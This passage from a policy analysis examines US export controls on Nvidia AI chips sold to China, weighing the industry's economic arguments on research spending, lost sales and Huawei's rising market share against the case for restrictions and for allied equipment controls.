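A chip below the threshold still isn't legal for every use. A separate rule bars American chips from Chinese supercomputers that exceed a certain computing power within a fixed volume of space. IFP calculated that about 2,700 H20s would be enough to reach that limit. Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million, which they would have had to divide among nearly 500 separate clusters to comply. IFP thought that DeepSeek's H800 cluster had probably broken the same rule. When the government stopped H20 sales in April 2025, it cited the supercomputer restriction,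 according to a note IFP added to its analysis. If IFP is right, Nvidia could design a chip below the threshold and still break the rules by selling it, provided Nvidia had reason to know how the buyer would use it.

### Who chose the interconnect test

Evidence that a chipmaker suggested the interconnect test, knowing how easily it could design around it, would be the most damaging to the industry. Neither the 2022 rule nor Kendler's briefing says who proposed the test. Companies did have at least an opportunity to influence the test. In the 2023 rule, BIS says it consulted its technical advisory committees, one of its regular channels to industry, before issuing the 2022 rule. BIS then worked with them extensively on the revised limits.

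BIS doesn't say what the committees advised in 2022 or whether it showed them the interconnect limit, and the committees hold some sessions in private. None of these documents shows a company asking for the test.

The chips' specifications show how much computing power a threshold allowed, but not why officials chose it. The A800's figures would be the same whether officials overestimated the effect of slower links, wanted to leave Nvidia something to sell, or took the idea of limiting link speed from Nvidia.

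## What the economic evidence shows about revenue, research and market share

SIA's case against broad controls is mainly economic. In a summary of its comments on the October 2022 rule, SIA describes a "virtuous cycle" in which American chipmakers sell worldwide, spend about a fifth of their revenue on research, and use the results to make better chips, which bring in more revenue. A control that closes a large market therefore cuts research as well as sales. SIA adds that if the United States acts alone, foreign rivals can invest in their own research and outcompete the American companies.

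This argument against controls on AI chips holds only if lost sales in China reduce a company's total sales, lower sales reduce its research, and a foreign supplier can take the business. Nvidia's accounts provide little evidence that lower sales reduce research, but the Chinese market provides more evidence that rivals can take the business.

### What a lost sale costs in research

If American chipmakers spend a fifth of revenue on research and cut it in proportion to lost sales, controls that cost them $10 billion in sales would reduce research by $2 billion. But Nvidia, which has the most AI chip sales at stake, spends a much smaller share. In the quarter to April 2026, it spent $6.3 billion on research, about 8% of its $81.6 billion revenue (Nvidia, 2026).

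| Ratio used | Share of revenue spent on research | Research lost with $10 billion of sales |
|---|---|---|
| SIA's figure for the industry | about 20% | $2.0 billion |
| Nvidia, quarter to April 2025 | 9.1% | $0.91 billion |
| Nvidia, quarter to April 2026 | 7.7% | $0.77 billion |

SIA's one-fifth ratio therefore overstates the loss by a factor of about two and a half when the lost sales are Nvidia's. It may be about right for other members, but most of them have no advanced AI chip to sell to China. The ratio is more relevant to controls on ordinary chips than to controls on the H20.

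Even the lower figure depends on Nvidia cutting research in proportion to lost sales, which it doesn't need to do. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share repurchases. Its operating expenses, which include research, sales and administration, were $9.2 billion. A company with that much spare cash can lose several billion dollars of sales without cancelling a research project, though a smaller chipmaker with thin profits might have to cancel some.

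A better version of the argument rests on incentives rather than cash. Designing an advanced chip costs about the same however many customers buy it, so a smaller market makes the next design less worthwhile. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues similarly in *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) that the American market alone is too small to support globally competitive technology companies. That may be true in general, but the controls on China still leave Nvidia most of the world to sell to, and demand there has grown enormously.

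### Nvidia after the H20 ban

The government stopped H20 sales suddenly in April 2025, which makes the effect on Nvidia easier to see. The company took a $4.5 billion charge, more than its research budget for the quarter, for H20 stock it could no longer sell and supplies it had committed to buy.

Nvidia's charge mostly measures the cost of changing the rule after the company had built the chips, though it is often quoted as the cost of the ban itself. If the government had announced the ban a year ahead, Nvidia could have avoided much of the charge but would still have lost the sales. The charge is therefore better evidence that the rules are unpredictable than that they are too strict, both of which the industry complains about.

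Nvidia's research spending did not fall after the ban. In the quarter to April 2026 it was 58 percent higher than a year earlier, while revenue was 85 percent higher. Nvidia might have spent even more on research if it had kept a Chinese market, but the ban did not start the downward spiral that SIA's argument predicts.

When the government relaxed the controls, little of the revenue came back. Nvidia earned about $60 million from the H20 licences granted in August 2025. H200 sales in China brought in less than $890 million in the quarter to July 2026. In November, Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter and assumed that none would come from data-centre computing sales to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

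China used to provide a much larger share of Nvidia's revenue. McGuire (2025), in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a study for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts it at 20 to 25 percent before the controls. If China still provided a fifth, the $115.8 billion Nvidia earned in the quarter to October 2026 would be the other four-fifths. The missing sales would then be about $29 billion, a rough estimate of the most that the lost market could now be worth each quarter. Those sales would pay for $2.2 billion of research a quarter at Nvidia's ratio of research spending to revenue from April, or $5.8 billion at SIA's ratio.

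The real loss is probably much smaller, because the calculation assumes that Chinese customers would have increased their spending as fast as everyone else, that Nvidia could have made the extra chips, and that Beijing would have let companies buy them. McGuire reports that American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. He thinks this is mainly because Chinese companies can't get enough chips, so the gap is partly a result of the controls and can't show what China would have bought without them.

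### Why the boom doesn't settle the matter

The chip industry has grown very fast while the controls have been in force. Worldwide sales were $517.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 24.1 percent on the previous quarter, according to SIA figures reported in Chen's *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter* (2026). September's sales were $172.6 billion, against $69.9 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *September Chip Sales Rise 146.8% Before Chip Index Falls 12.25%* (2026).

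The controls may have reduced American companies' sales even during a boom. Their cost is the difference between what those companies sold and what they would have sold without the controls, which can't be worked out from sales growth alone. Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year, but it could still have been, say, a fifth lower than it would have been without the controls.

SIA's totals also include sales by foreign companies and chips of every kind, not just the controlled ones. Much of the recent growth is in memory, which EconoTimes' *AI Memory Demand Lifts 2026 Global Semiconductor Sales Outlook to $1.8 Trillion* (2026) names as the main reason for a sharply higher 2026 forecast. Sales in China grew 124.9 percent in the year to September, according to SIA figures in the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *刷新历史纪录！全球芯片Q3销售额破3.47万亿元* (2026). Most kinds of chip can enter China freely, so this growth doesn't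 mean the controls had no effect there.

The boom does matter to SIA's argument in another way. When Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a chip it is barred from selling to China can go to another customer, so the control costs it very little. McGuire says Nvidia can barely keep up with American demand. In one quarter of 2026, the company raised its supply commitments from $279 billion to $390 billion, which suggests it was still trying to catch up.

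Chips are not perfectly interchangeable. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China and could not simply redirect its stock when the ban came. If factories expand or demand falls, losing the Chinese market would also hurt more than it does during a shortage.

Nvidia still receives some Chinese money despite the export controls. McGuire wrote in December 2025 that American rules let Chinese companies rent from cloud providers the Nvidia chips they could not buy. He added that the chip shortage had kept Chinese cloud companies from building large data centres abroad, leaving that business to American companies, which are among Nvidia's largest customers. An estimate that counts only lost exports to China misses both effects.

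### Nvidia and Huawei in China

SIA's warning about foreign rivals has more evidence behind it. Jensen Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia had "about 95% market share" in China before the controls, according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). By the first half of 2026, its share was 34 percent and Huawei's was 28 percent, according to research firm IDC's figures in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

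Huang has an interest in making the comparison dramatic, and he may not have measured the market as IDC does, but IDC's figures also show a steep fall. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips to China in those six months, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, which implies a drop of about 530,000. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from a little over 300,000, an increase equal to about half of Nvidia's decline. Alibaba's chip company, T-Head, had 7 percent of the market, and nine of the eleven Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks shipped more than the year before.

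IDC's figure for Nvidia is hard to reconcile with the company's own accounts, which show very little revenue from licensed AI chips in China. The figure may include weaker products that needed no licence, or chips that server makers had bought earlier. IDC also counts chips rather than computing power, so a weak chip raises a company's share as much as a strong one. Its figures are therefore better evidence of which companies are gaining customers than of how much computing power China has.

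China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026) attributes the decline in Nvidia's share to US restrictions, China's promotion of domestic chips, and China's requirement that companies get approval to import Nvidia's. The H200 is an example of the effect of China's policies. The United States had allowed each Chinese company to buy up to 100,000, but by August ByteDance and Tencent had received only about 10,000 each, according to 凤凰网's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026).

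McGuire wrote in December 2025 that Beijing's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips, because China needed all the computing power it could find. Washington then allowed the much better H200, yet sales volumes stayed small. Beijing may have been holding out for an even better chip, but a real preference for domestic chips now seems the simpler explanation. If so, looser American rules alone cannot restore Nvidia's old market in China.

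### Did the controls speed up China's chipmakers?

ITIF blames the controls for that preference. It argues that they gave Chinese companies a reason to replace American suppliers and a larger market in which to do it, and that Washington is therefore speeding up the rise of Chinese companies when it wants to slow it.

But Beijing's campaign began before the controls on AI chips. ITIF itself lists Chinese state investments in the chip industry of 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The first came eight years before the October 2022 rule, so the rule can't have created the policy.

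The controls may still have made Beijing's policy more effective. A Chinese AI company that could buy Nvidia's chips had little commercial reason to choose Huawei's, even if Beijing wanted it to. Once it could not count on Nvidia, it had to make Huawei's chips work, and Huawei gained both revenue and experience from demanding customers. Huawei's shipments rose sharply after the H20 ban, which fits this account, but Beijing's pressure on buyers could explain the rise equally well. Because the ban and the pressure came in the same period, market shares can't separate their effects.

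A company can also win customers without catching up technically. ITIF said analysts expected Huawei's Ascend 910C to match Nvidia's H100 at 60 to 70 percent of the cost. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C delivered only 60 percent of the H100's performance.

ITIF's history of the Ascend line also supports the case for export controls. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, manufactured Huawei's original Ascend 910 in 2019. American restrictions forced Huawei to move production to mainland China, and the chip's 2022 successor was, in ITIF's words, "a slight improvement over the original". According to McGuire, China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, was still limited to a 7-nanometre process in 2025 because it could not buy the equipment for a more advanced one. Nvidia last used that process for the A100, released in 2020.

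Memory has been another bottleneck. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could obtain up to 1.5 million pieces of processor silicon in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 AI chips, because it was short of the high-bandwidth memory that goes beside the processor. The United States had restricted that memory in December 2024.

McGuire measured the gap by multiplying the number of chips each company makes by the performance of each chip. Public estimates of Huawei's production vary widely, so he used a central case near the top of the range and a high case with twice as many chips. IDC's shipment figures now give a partial check on both cases.

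| Year | Huawei chips, central case | Huawei chips, high case | High case as a share of Nvidia's computing output | Huawei shipments in the first half (IDC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | about 5% | more than 300,000 |
| 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | about 4% | 572,000 |
| 2027 | 2 million | 4 million | about 2% | not yet available |

At its early 2026 pace, Huawei would ship about 1.1 million chips that year, slightly more than in McGuire's central case and far fewer than in his high one. The comparison is rough, because IDC counts shipments within China and some of Huawei's chips may contain silicon made earlier in Taiwan. But McGuire calculated that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would have less than half of Nvidia's output.

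McGuire is a critic of SIA's lobbying and wrote the study to argue against selling the H200. But his main finding doesn't contradict SIA's warning, because Huawei can take a large share of the Chinese market while producing a tiny fraction of the computing power that Nvidia sells worldwide. Nvidia would then lose customers while China remained short of computing power.

A government that wants to limit Chinese AI might accept that result, even if SIA's members would not. McGuire estimated that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. The sales that would help Nvidia most would therefore also do the most to relieve China's shortage.

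The argument for restraint in export controls is stronger over a longer period. If Chinese manufacturers eventually overcome their equipment problems, they will already have customers and software built around their chips, and the United States will have lost a source of influence. McGuire's forecast ends in 2027, so it can't rule this out.

### What agreement with allies can add

SIA says controls work best when other supplier countries adopt them too. How much this matters depends on who else could supply the product.

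ITIF and IDC name Huawei and other Chinese companies as the rivals in AI chips. An agreement with Japan, the Netherlands or South Korea would not stop Huawei from selling to Alibaba. There is also no obvious allied company to replace Nvidia in China, which is the danger SIA warns of when it argues against unilateral controls. Taiwan matters because its factories could make chips for Chinese designers, but the foreign direct product rule already lets Washington prohibit that without a matching Taiwanese rule.

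Export controls have not always stopped the production they prohibit. McGuire says TSMC illicitly made nearly three million pieces of Ascend silicon for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. The US might have caught this sooner if it had cooperated more closely with Taiwan, so allies can help enforce controls on AI chips even when the US doesn't need their agreement to impose them.

Chipmaking equipment is different, because Dutch and Japanese companies make machines that China needs. If only American companies stop selling, China may buy from their competitors, and the United States would lose the business without achieving much. ITIF, which opposes most of the chip controls, praises the Biden administration for bringing Japan and the Netherlands into the equipment controls: "It's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish." McGuire, who wants the chip controls kept, also sees value in the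 equipment restrictions, which he credits with holding SMIC back.

SIA is therefore right about the value of allied support for equipment controls, but that doesn't mean Washington should wait for allies before acting. American toolmakers alone bore the cost of the 2022 equipment controls for at least three months, until the Dutch and Japanese agreed to join, and probably for longer, since both countries still had to write their own rules.

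Waiting would have spared them that cost, but it would also have given Chinese factories time to stock up on American machines. Acting first may also have made Washington's request more credible, because a government that had already restricted its own companies could not easily be accused of seeking a commercial advantage. But the allies might have refused, leaving American companies with the unequal terms that SIA feared. The MATCH Act's supporters think allied controls on equipment still have gaps four years later.

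A deadline for talks with allies would address much of SIA's concern without giving reluctant governments a veto. Washington could negotiate for a fixed period, impose the control alone if the talks failed, and review it if foreign suppliers then replaced American ones. SIA's 2023 proposal for a temporary licensing policy would have protected American sales during the talks, but it would also have reduced the pressure on other governments to agree.
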